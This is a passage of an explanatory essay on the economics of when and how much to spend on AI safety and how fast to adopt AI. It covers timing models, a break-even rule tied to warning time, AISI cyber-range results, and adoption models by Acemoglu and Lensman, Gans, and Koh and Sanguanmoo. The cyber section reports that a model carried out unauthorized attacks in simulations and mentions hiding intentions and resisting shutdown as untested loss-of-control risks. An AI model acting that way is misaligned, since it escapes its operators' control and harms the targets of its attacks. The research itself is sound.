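In the first model, extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is the product of the first three ratios:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely, yet work on it was worth about three times as much.

The second model assumes the opposite, that today's work attracts more work and this growth continues until AI arrives. Adding 1 percent to the work already done on a problem then adds 1 percent to the eventual total, whenever AI comes. An extra unit of work matters more on the problem that has had less attention, but a short deadline no longer gives an advantage. The ratio of the value of work on early arrival to that of work on late arrival is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much.

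Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The models gave solid reason to think that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and weak reason to put more effort into preparing for early arrival. The estimates could hardly support a firmer preference, since the most extreme values in the table allow the first ratio to be anything from about 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the assumption about diminishing returns matters a lot. If the benefit of an extra unit were inversely proportional to the square root of the total instead of the total itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the first model would rate the two kinds of work about equally.

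The probabilities have likely changed more since 2015 than any other input to the calculation. With the other medians unchanged, even the second model favors work on early arrival once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. Ord accepted the argument in a postscript, describing direct research as a hedge against AI arriving sooner than expected. His *Broad Timelines* has since recommended a portfolio of work suited to many possible dates. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models how philanthropists should spread their spending over time and concludes that they should probably be spending more now.

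People may still do too little work to prepare for AI arriving soon, because most of it will look foolish afterwards. If AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, then in 99 cases out of 100 a researcher who prepared for that will seem to have wasted years, even if the decision was right. Cotton-Barratt also warned that if researchers sound too confident that AI is coming soon and it doesn't, they may struggle to get attention for the more likely late arrival.

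### How much to spend

Ord and Cotton-Barratt compare kinds of work without asking how much society should spend on them in total. The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes up that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans reduced economic activity by about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

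In Jones's model, society spends the same share of GDP on safety every year for *T* years, after which AI either causes human extinction or is never a threat again. If *x* is the amount spent, the risk of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

In the baseline case, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it (φ = 0.5). α is set so that spending one year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. The danger comes after ten years, and only people already alive count. Jones finds that the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best share averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

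These shares appear to be much too high for the risks assumed. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the rest of an average person's life at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years, about a quarter of the cost. The formula seems to compare the whole benefit with only one year of the cost. If all ten years count, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

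Jones's broader conclusion still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is larger. With the full cost included, the right share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent for an initial risk of 10 percent and about 8 percent for a risk of 5 percent. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a much smaller budget, $100 billion or a third of 1 percent of GDP, as easy to justify. A risk only slightly above 2.4 percent would justify it.

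Jones offers less guidance on when to spend. The best share rises to 16.9 percent a year if the danger is 5 years away and falls to 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away, because more years of spending can make up for spending less in each. With the full cost included and a risk of 10 percent, the shares are roughly 28 percent and 6 percent. But in the model, a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as one spent in the last. Society also knows the date of the danger, learns nothing along the way and cannot wait for news, so a large best share is not an argument for starting today.

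Jones calculates the best share for each set of values as if society knew them, then averages these shares to get 8.1 percent. In that respect, the average is closer to a learn-then-act result than to advice for a government that has to choose a budget before it knows the values.

### The break-even condition

The comparison of acting now with waiting in the opening example leads to a general rule about timing. Suppose dangerous AI arrives with probability *p* and does harm *L* if nobody has prepared. Early work costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the harm. Late work costs *c*′, removes a share *l* and is necessary only if the danger proves real. The expected costs are

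Acting early: *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Waiting: *p*[*c*′ + (1 − *l*)*L*]

Early work is therefore better if

*c* < *p*[*c*′ + (*e* − *l*)*L*]

The left side is the cost of early work, which the government pays whether or not the danger is real. The right side is the probability of danger times what early work saves if the danger is real, which is the cost of late work plus the harm that early work would prevent and late work would not. In the opening example, either kind of work costs $10 billion, and the harm is $1,000 billion, of which early work removes half and late work 30 percent. Early work is therefore better if *p* is above 10/210, or about 4.8 percent.

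If late work is as effective as early work and costs the same, the condition becomes *c* < *pc*, which is false for every *p* below 1. Waiting then gives up no protection and saves the money if the danger turns out not to exist, so a government could be right to wait even if it put the chance of disaster at 90 percent.

But that government is counting on a warning that leaves enough time to do the work. Let *q* be the probability that it gets one if the danger is real, and suppose that otherwise it suffers the full harm. Early work is then better if

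*c* < *p*[*eL* − *q*(*lL* − *c*′)]

When late work also removes half of the harm and *p* is 10 percent, waiting costs $(100 − 49*q*) billion and acting early costs $60 billion, so early work is better whenever *q* is below about 82 percent. For example, if there is a one-in-four chance of being too late, it is better to act early, even though late work done in time would be as effective as early work.

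The value of *q* depends on the lead time of the work and on the **warning time**, which is the interval between clear evidence that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. The government can safely wait only if the warning time is longer than the lead time. Suppose, for illustration, that after the evidence appears, the capability has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives. Then *q* = *e*^(−lead time/average warning time), where *e* ≈ 2.718, and *q* exceeds 82 percent only if the lead time is less than about a fifth of the average warning time. With five years' warning on average, the government would have to finish the work within about a year.

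The government would not need a warning if it knew the arrival date. It could wait until the last moment that left enough time to do the research, when it would have learned as much as possible about the systems it had to make safe. But it cannot identify that moment without knowing the date.

Research started now could also finish too late to be useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that this would happen to many research investments if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A project that takes five years helps only if dangerous AI is more than five years away, and starting it now rather than waiting for a warning matters only if the warning would come less than five years before dangerous AI arrives. People who expect dangerous AI very soon should therefore choose shorter projects.

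### The skeptics' case for waiting

People who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous can accept the break-even condition but dispute the numbers. They can argue that the probability of danger is low and that the warning will be long, because AI improves unevenly and companies will sell many flawed, limited systems before anyone builds one that could do great harm. They can add that researchers who start now will study the wrong systems. In 2014, for example, nobody could test a safety method on anything like today's chatbots. Even Ord, who wants more work on existential risk, suggested that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research.

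The claim about studying the wrong systems affects the result most. The next table keeps the opening example's costs and harm but assumes that late work removes half of the harm. It shows how low the chance of a timely warning must be for early work to be better.

| Probability of danger | Early work removes 50 percent of the harm | Early work removes 5 percent of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never better | never better |
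| 3% | 34% | never better |
| 5% | 61% | never better |
| 10% | 82% | never better |
| 50% | 98% | 6% |

If early work is only a tenth as good as late work, even someone who shares Irving's 50 percent estimate of the danger should wait, unless a timely warning is very unlikely. For a skeptic who puts the danger at 1 percent and the chance of a timely warning at 90 percent, early work costs $19.5 billion, doing nothing costs $10 billion and waiting costs $5.6 billion. Because doing nothing costs less than early work, this skeptic should not fund the early program even if the late one were impossible.

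Larger stakes weaken the case for waiting but don't overturn it. If the possible harm is $100 trillion, early work that costs $10 billion and removes 5 percent of the harm saves an expected $50 billion by the same skeptic's estimate. Waiting for a 90 percent chance of much better work still saves more, but the government no longer has a good reason to choose only one of the two. The opening example assumed that the government could do the work only once. When the harm is so much larger than the cost, that assumption makes sense only if something other than money is scarce, such as capable researchers.

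The argument that early research may study the wrong systems also applies to only some safety work. It is strong against detailed research on a design that companies may abandon. It is weaker against training researchers or deciding which problems matter, because that work stays useful if the technology changes. The argument also weakens as dangerous systems get closer and start to resemble those already on sale. A skeptic who thinks dangerous AI would need a completely different design can still make it, and some forecasters have recently moved their dates later. Sarma and colleagues mention Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a well-known 2025 scenario, who moved from about 2027 to about 2030.

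### How much warning did the cyber tests give?

Recent tests of AI hacking offer some evidence on warning time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish. The attack involved 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

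AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It had stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer.

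About seven months passed between the first success on the small network and the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. If that were the average warning time in the invented example above, then at a 10 percent probability of danger, waiting would be the better policy only if the government could complete its late work in about six weeks. A company can install overdue security updates in six weeks, but a research program or a new law takes longer, and AISI could not have built its own test that quickly.

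The experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too.

A skeptic could reply that the warning began before April. AISI had tracked these abilities since 2023, and when it reported the first success it said that future models would be more capable and urged organizations to invest in defense at once. OpenAI also said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out its highest cyber risk level, "Critical". Governments had years of evidence that the capability was growing, and were surprised mainly by how fast it grew at the end. How much warning a government had depends on how clear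 the evidence must be before it will act, and a government that waits for a model to break into a hardened network has had none.

The two networks also do not measure the speed of progress exactly. AISI had not finished Zero Energy in April, so nobody knows how the models of that time would have done on it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the intrusion, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models better access than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, it solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none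 of the challenges in the most difficult class.

AISI told the models to attack the two networks, so the results show what the models can do for someone who gives them a target. The tests did not cover loss of control, so they do not show whether a model would attack anyone against its operators' wishes, hide its intentions from them or keep running after they tried to shut it down. Skill at breaking into networks would help a system escape, but it is not evidence that a system would try. AISI studies unsanctioned behavior separately, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

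In the break-even condition, the cyber results therefore mainly affect *q*, the chance of a warning that comes in time. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can accept all of these results without changing *p*, but would find it harder to stay confident that there will be signs of dangerous capabilities years before they arrive.

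## Slow adoption while harms reveal themselves: Acemoglu and Lensman's model

A government can also limit the harm from a new technology by slowing its adoption, though it loses some of the benefits every year. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI if its harms might take decades to appear.

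In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one. A sector produces QO a year with the old technology and αQN with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. QO grows at the rate gO and QN at the faster rate gN. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful. From then on, a sector that uses it suffers damage of δQN a year, which is at least as much as it produces with the technology. The planner would like every sector to go back to the old technology, but each sector using the new one when the disaster strikes has a probability η of being locked in forever. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less. A sector that has not yet adopted the technology loses nothing when the disaster strikes, so holding back has a quasi-option value.

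### How belief in a disaster falls

Let μ be the planner's probability that a disaster will ever come. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If it is not coming, every year is quiet. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disaster after *t* quiet years are

μ/(1 − μ) = *e*^(−λ*t*) × μ₀/(1 − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the initial belief. The rate at which the belief changes is therefore

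μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman sum this up as "no news is good news". In their numerical example, μ₀ is 20 percent and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, the odds have fallen from 1:4 to about 1:11, a probability of 8.4 percent. The planner learns most from quiet years when μ is near one half. A planner already certain that a disaster is coming would stay certain and conclude only that it is late.

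The **hazard** is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Here it is μλ/12, which starts at about 0.08 percent and falls as μ falls.

### When a sector should switch

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQN − QO > μλη [ QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN) ]

where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year of being locked in, and the brackets contain the cost if that happens. The sector loses the old technology's future output and suffers damage that exceeds what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows at the rate g into a present value.

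One example is a sector where the damage would be twice the new technology's output (δ = 2), with gO at 2 percent, gN at 2.6 percent, ρ at 4 percent, η at one half and α at 1. The two technologies start out equally productive. After 20 years the new one produces 12.7 percent more, but the expected loss from lock-in is 27.5 percent of the old technology's yearly output, so the sector should wait. After 30 years the gain is 19.7 percent and the expected loss is 17.9 percent, so the sector should have switched by then, about a year earlier.

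The condition depends only on the current belief. Acemoglu and Lensman describe gradual adoption as a way to learn more, but in their equations, expecting to be more confident later does not delay adoption. Until a disaster occurs, every sector can return to the old technology at no cost, so adopting this year does not restrict next year's choice. As in Webster's condition, expected learning then does not affect the first step, and a planner who thought the hazard would stay at today's level forever would make the same choice today. A sector waits because a disaster might strike while it is using the technology.

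### Forty to sixty years

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage varies evenly across sectors, from one to five times output. They set the initial belief at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser misuses. They compare two growth rates for the new technology, based on a forecast of how much AI and other automation could add to US growth. The table applies their formulas, assuming no disaster occurs.

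| Year | Belief in a disaster | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because the sectors differ. If all of them faced the same damage, they would all switch on the same day. As it is, the safest sectors go first, and the planner allows use wherever δ is below

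*L* = α + (ρ − gN) [ (α − QO/QN)/(μλη) − (QO/QN)/(ρ − gO) ]

The acceleration comes from the μ in the denominator. Once the belief is low, it halves about every 14 years, and each halving roughly doubles the excess damage the planner will risk. A fall in the belief from 4 percent to 2 percent therefore opens many more sectors than a fall from 16 percent to 8 percent.

This shape is less general than the slow start. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) considers sectors that differ in how well the technology suits them rather than in how much damage it could do. With such sectors, in a simplified case where both technologies grow equally fast, adoption slows over time once the belief is low. Acceleration also requires that the new technology's growth advantage not be too large. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) stated this condition backwards in the working paper and corrected it for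 publication.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

The faster-growing technology should be introduced in year 9 instead of year 18, because it is soon much more productive than the old one. From about year 22, however, fewer sectors should use it than if it grew more slowly, and full adoption takes 59 years instead of 43.

In the sector with δ = 2, the faster technology produces 72 percent more than the old one after 30 years. That gain is still smaller than the expected loss from lock-in, which is 120 percent of the old technology's yearly output, so the sector should still wait. Damage is proportional to QN, so it grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent, and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also makes the technology's future benefits worth more, but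 waiting a year gives up only that year's benefit. As gN approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

This result depends heavily on 3.8 percent being close to 4 percent. If the discount rate is 5 percent and nothing else changes, the faster technology reaches full adoption in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36. The faster one is also more widely adopted until then. Anyone who uses the model to argue that rapid AI progress calls for slower adoption must therefore also defend a particular discount rate.

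Private companies would move faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. In another of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company counts only the square root of δ, so it treats damage of four times output as only twice output. Companies adopt the technology everywhere in about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one. A tax on use could correct this. In a sector where δ is 4, the tax after 30 years should be about 19 percent of output at the lower growth rate and 132 percent at the higher one, which is high enough to stop companies from using the technology. A single tax rate for all sectors cannot change the order in which they adopt, and that order may be wrong. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-damage sectors choose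 freely while barring the others until a set date.

### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption that damage grows with capability affects the results most. The online appendix replaces it with fixed damage of one to five times initial output. Faster growth then always favors faster adoption, and full adoption takes about 20 years at the lower growth rate and 10 at the higher one. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage fits AI better, since a system that writes better can spread more convincing disinformation. But some harms probably have a ceiling. If students already have a chatbot do all their homework, a better chatbot can't reduce their learning much further. Where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favors faster adoption even if damage is proportional to capability.

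The planner in the model learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. At the lower growth rate, the planner's belief falls from 20 to 9 percent in the first 18 years, when no sector is using it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class the model as one of learning by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators may discover harms through use, and that learning this way generally favors faster adoption. If the planner's belief stayed at 20 percent, the first sectors would not adopt the slower-growing technology until year 37, and at most 70 percent of sectors would ever adopt it. At most 10 percent would ever adopt the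 faster-growing one.

The planner is also risk neutral, valuing an extra dollar equally in good times and bad. That is hard to justify for losses as large as those in the example. If a disaster struck in year 43, just as the last sectors were adopting the slower-growing technology, half of all sectors would be locked in and the damage would be about 1.7 times the economy's total output. A planner with logarithmic utility, to whom losing all output is infinitely bad, would never adopt the technology, because the damage grows faster than the old technology's output and even a few locked-in sectors would eventually do more damage than the whole economy could offset. Risk aversion would therefore make adoption slower still, at least with these damages. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which estimates what a planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, also uses logarithmic utility in one version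 and concludes that even then, society spends far too little on AI safety.

Finally, the model assumes that people survive the disaster and can respond to it. Half of the sectors that adopted the technology go back to the old one, and those that never adopted it carry on as before. Human extinction would end even the sectors that never adopted AI. The planner in the model also cannot prevent the disaster, which arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Slow adoption only reduces the number of sectors exposed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends releasing AI in stages and watching for problems, but describes this as insufficient for severe harms, which call for precautions in advance. The model is therefore more useful for harms like disinformation or lost learning than for the danger that worries Irving.

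### What quiet years do not reveal

The rule for updating μ counts every year without a disaster as evidence about the technology in general, because the model assumes that greater capability makes a disaster more damaging but no more likely. Ten such years with weak systems therefore count as evidence about the much stronger systems that come later.

Suppose instead that the danger begins only above a certain capability, which AI will reach in year 30. No disaster will occur in the first 30 years whether or not the later systems are dangerous, so the planner should still put the probability of a disaster at 20 percent. A planner who follows the rule will have lowered it to about 5 percent by then, and will be expanding use of the slower-growing technology beyond 29 percent of sectors. If the planner knew where the threshold was, the best policy would instead be to use the technology safely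 in every sector for 30 years and then give it up everywhere, because at 20 percent the expected loss exceeds the gain even where the damage would be smallest.

Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether there is one. A planner might divide the initial 20 percent equally between a danger already present in today's systems and one that only stronger systems would bring. Thirty quiet years would then lower the total to about 13 percent. The total cannot fall below 11 percent until the stronger systems exist, because quiet years are evidence only against the danger in today's systems.

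*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical model of such a danger, in which an AI system stays near a safe state while a parameter is below a critical value and jumps to a very different state once the parameter exceeds it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, likewise separates the danger of each month spent at a given capability level from the danger of each step to a higher level.

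The harm from a step may also come late. In Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), raising a stock to an untried level can trigger a catastrophe that strikes only after a random delay, so one may already be under way. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the levels already tried are safe, but only slowly. If the average delay were 20 years, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, it would take about 14 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds that a given step had triggered one. A company that released a stronger system every year would learn very little about each one before releasing the next.

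Skeptics can reasonably answer that many harms have no threshold. If weak systems already cause some disinformation or loss of learning, people will see the problem grow and can use it to judge stronger systems. The model omits such partial warnings too, since its planner observes either a disaster or nothing. Minor incidents would make the planner think a disaster is more likely, and a long period without even minor incidents would be stronger evidence of safety than a long period without a disaster.

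### GATE: uncertainty about how useful AI will be

Climate economists often use integrated assessment models, which represent how a physical process and the economy affect each other. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is such a model for AI. Investment increases computing power, which determines how many work tasks AI can perform. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

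In the standard version, the planner knows from the start how much computing power each stage of automation will take. An optional module replaces this knowledge with probabilities for several possible paths. The paths are identical at first, but every path except the true one levels off before AI can do everything. When AI automates more tasks than a path allows, the planner rules out that path and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion.

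Suppose the planner sees a 30 percent chance that automation will stop at 40 percent of tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 70 percent and a 40 percent chance that it will reach all tasks. The planner's beliefs don't change until AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, because the three paths are identical up to that point. Once automation passes 40 percent, the probability of full automation rises to 57 percent, and once it passes 70 percent, the planner is certain of full automation.

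This is active learning, because what the planner learns depends on how large a system it has trained. It avoids the mistake in the "no news is good news" rule, since the planner cannot tell from early results what happens after the paths diverge. But GATE's planner is uncertain about how useful AI will become, not how dangerous. Epoch AI also assumes that the true path always reaches full automation, so the planner's doubts always turn out to be too pessimistic.

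Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce or delay investment in AI, partly because the planner is risk averse. But some of the effect may reflect lower expectations rather than uncertainty itself, since the planner is sure of full automation in the standard version of the model and not in the uncertain version. Parson and Karwat warned about confusing these two effects in climate models.

GATE's other optional module represents the benefits of AI research that go to people who did not pay for it. Companies tend to spend too little on such research, but GATE has a single planner and no companies. Epoch AI therefore makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. The planner draws up one plan on that basis and keeps to it, even as the returns turn out higher than expected. The planner doesn't learn because its false belief stands in for a lack of incentive. A company that captures a third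 of the benefits of its research would still capture only a third after discovering how large they are. If the planner could learn, it would correct its estimate and spend the right amount, removing the shortfall that the module is meant to represent.

GATE simulates the economic effects of automation but does not include a disaster like the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, so it cannot show whether slowing down is worthwhile. It can help estimate how much output the economy would lose by slowing down, because users can cap the size of training runs or tax computer hardware in the simulation.

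## Learning about harms by using AI: the models of Gans and of Koh and Sanguanmoo

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns about AI's harms just by letting time pass. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that many harms will not become apparent until people use the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of the argument from Economic Policy, the journal that published it, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing the risks of advanced AI, quotes a similar view, that nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave before its release, partly because users may find new applications for it.

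### Full adoption as an experiment

In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses a rate of use *x* between 0 and 1 in each period. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and discounts second-period results by a factor δ below 1.

If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the first-period rate of use, *x*₁. Using AI at 30 percent of full scale gives a 30 percent chance of detecting the harm, and not using it teaches nothing. If no harm appears, the planner's belief falls to

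μ(1 − *x*₁) / [ μ(1 − *x*₁) + 1 − μ ]

A planner who could never learn would use AI fully if μ is below *b*/*d* and otherwise not at all. Now suppose the planner can learn and can also undo adoption. After a period of full use the planner knows the truth, gives AI up if it is harmful and keeps it if it is not. Full use is therefore worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

which is at least zero if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

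No partial rate of use is better than both full use and no use, so the planner should adopt fully when this condition holds and not adopt at all otherwise.

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent for a planner who cannot learn. At a 35 percent chance of harm, full use loses 0.40 on average in the first period. It gains an average of 0.585 in the second, after discounting, because the planner keeps using AI only if it has proved harmless. The expected net gain from the experiment is therefore 0.185.

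A cautious trial is not worthwhile in this example, because first-period use has to reach about 66 percent before the trial is better than staying out. If use is below 38 percent, even a clean record leaves the chance of harm above 25 percent, so the planner would give AI up whatever the trial showed.

### When adoption cannot be undone

In Gans's other case, the planner can never reduce the rate of use. If harm appears after the first period, the sectors that have adopted AI are stuck with it, and the planner can only stop the rest from following. As long as a clean record would persuade the planner to adopt fully, the expected value is

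(*x*₁ + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*₁(1 − *x*₁)

The first term is what the planner would expect from using AI at rate *x*₁ now and fully later, whatever happened in between. The second is the value of the news. It is zero if nobody uses AI, because then there is no news, and zero if everybody does, because then there is nobody left to protect. It is largest at *x*₁ = 1/2. Taking both terms into account, the best rate is

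*x*₁ = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*) / [ 2δμ(*d* − *b*) ]

or full use if this exceeds 1. At a 20 percent chance of harm it gives about 69 percent. The next table uses the same values of *b*, *d* and δ.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period use without learning | With learning, if use can be undone | With learning, if use cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
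| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more careful, because some sectors should wait until others have tried the technology. A pessimistic planner may still adopt some AI to learn from it. At 28 percent, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good but still adopts 42 percent of it. Above about 29 percent, the lasting damage to early adopters outweighs the value of learning.

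These figures differ from those given by the formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft, two of which are misprinted. The reversible condition has *d* − δ*b*, but the algebra in the proof gives *d* + δ*b*. The minus sign would raise the limit from 39 to 61 percent, yet at a 50 percent chance of harm, which is below that limit, full use would lose 0.55. The misprint in the formula for irreversible adoption would give 94 percent instead of 69.

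### What a laboratory would have to catch

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning". A laboratory finds a real danger with probability λ, however many people use AI. If adoption can be undone, the planner makes the same first-period choice as without learning, which is to adopt if the chance of harm is below 25 percent and wait if it is above. This is because the choice changes neither what the laboratory will find nor what the planner can do about it. If adoption cannot be undone, an optimistic planner has a reason to wait for the laboratory's result. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner should put off all adoption if λ is above about 37 percent.

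Gans thinks Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay to learn about harms first, but the sectors in their model delay adoption to avoid using the technology when a disaster strikes, not to learn.

The model can also show how good a laboratory must be to replace learning by use. For the planner who puts the chance of harm at 35 percent and can undo adoption, waiting for the laboratory is better than experimenting on everyone if the laboratory catches more than about 58 percent of real dangers. That seems achievable for a medical device. Gans expects laboratories to do worse where the harm depends on how people respond, and they can err in either direction. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behavior once everyone has it. A chatbot that discourages students at first may later give them new ways to learn.

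Gans also considers spending money to make harms smaller, for example by time-stamping digital records now so that people can recognize later forgeries. A planner who can limit the damage should adopt faster, not more slowly as the draft argues. The draft is right that this planner has less to gain from learning, but the experiment also does less harm, and that effect is larger. If *d* falls from 4 to 3, the planner should adopt fully at any chance of harm up to 49 percent instead of 39.

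### When the company knows more than the regulator

Gans's planner makes every decision and sees all the evidence. In practice, a company decides how fast to develop and release its AI, usually knows more than the regulator, and does not bear all of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well even if the regulator knows nothing about what the company will learn or how.

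Their company can raise the level of a technology over time but never lower it. It learns by doing, as it scales the technology up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. It learns at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks, for example because other people suffer some of the damage. The regulator can tax, subsidize or forbid any path the company might take. It judges each rule by its **worst-case guarantee**, the expected benefit to society if the company happens to learn in the way that makes the rule perform worst. The best rule achieves

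max over rules of ( min over ways of learning of E[ benefit to society ] )

A stricter version also takes the minimum over the company's preferences.

In an invented example, a company can take one further step with its AI. Society gains 1 if the step is harmless and loses 3 if it is harmful, as in Gans's example, while the company gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful. Society should want the step only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, but the company will take it if the chance is below 50 percent. The regulator estimates the chance at 35 percent and expects to learn nothing more. If the company also learns nothing, it goes ahead, and society loses 0.40 on average. If the company learns the truth first, society gains 0.65 on average. The regulator does not know whether the company will learn the truth, so leaving the company free guarantees society an average of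 only −0.40, while a ban guarantees 0. If the regulator's estimate were 20 percent, it should permit the step, which would be worth at least 0.20 to society on average.

The ban gives up the whole 0.65 if the company knows the truth. Koh and Sanguanmoo admit in the earlier paper that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it for technologies where the worst case is plausible and very bad.

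### Why a ceiling gives the best guarantee

Their rule for the general case is an **adaptive speed limit**. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That path becomes a ceiling, and the company can do what it likes below it, without tax or subsidy. The ceiling adapts because the regulator's plan depends on what it learns. If the regulator's plan were that of Gans's planner with a 20 percent chance of harm and irreversible adoption, the company could go up to 69 percent of full use in the first period and, if no harm had appeared, to 100 percent in the second.

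No rule can guarantee society a better outcome than the regulator's own best plan, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The ceiling also never does worse than that plan. If the company stays at the ceiling, it carries out the plan. If it goes more slowly, it has had bad news or wants to be able to stop if bad news comes, and society benefits at least as much from the caution because it has more to lose. In the example, the company declines the step only if it thinks harm is more than 50 percent likely, and at those odds society also wants it to decline. The company's wish to go ahead is much less informative, because the company might have found that the chance of harm is 5 percent or 45 percent.

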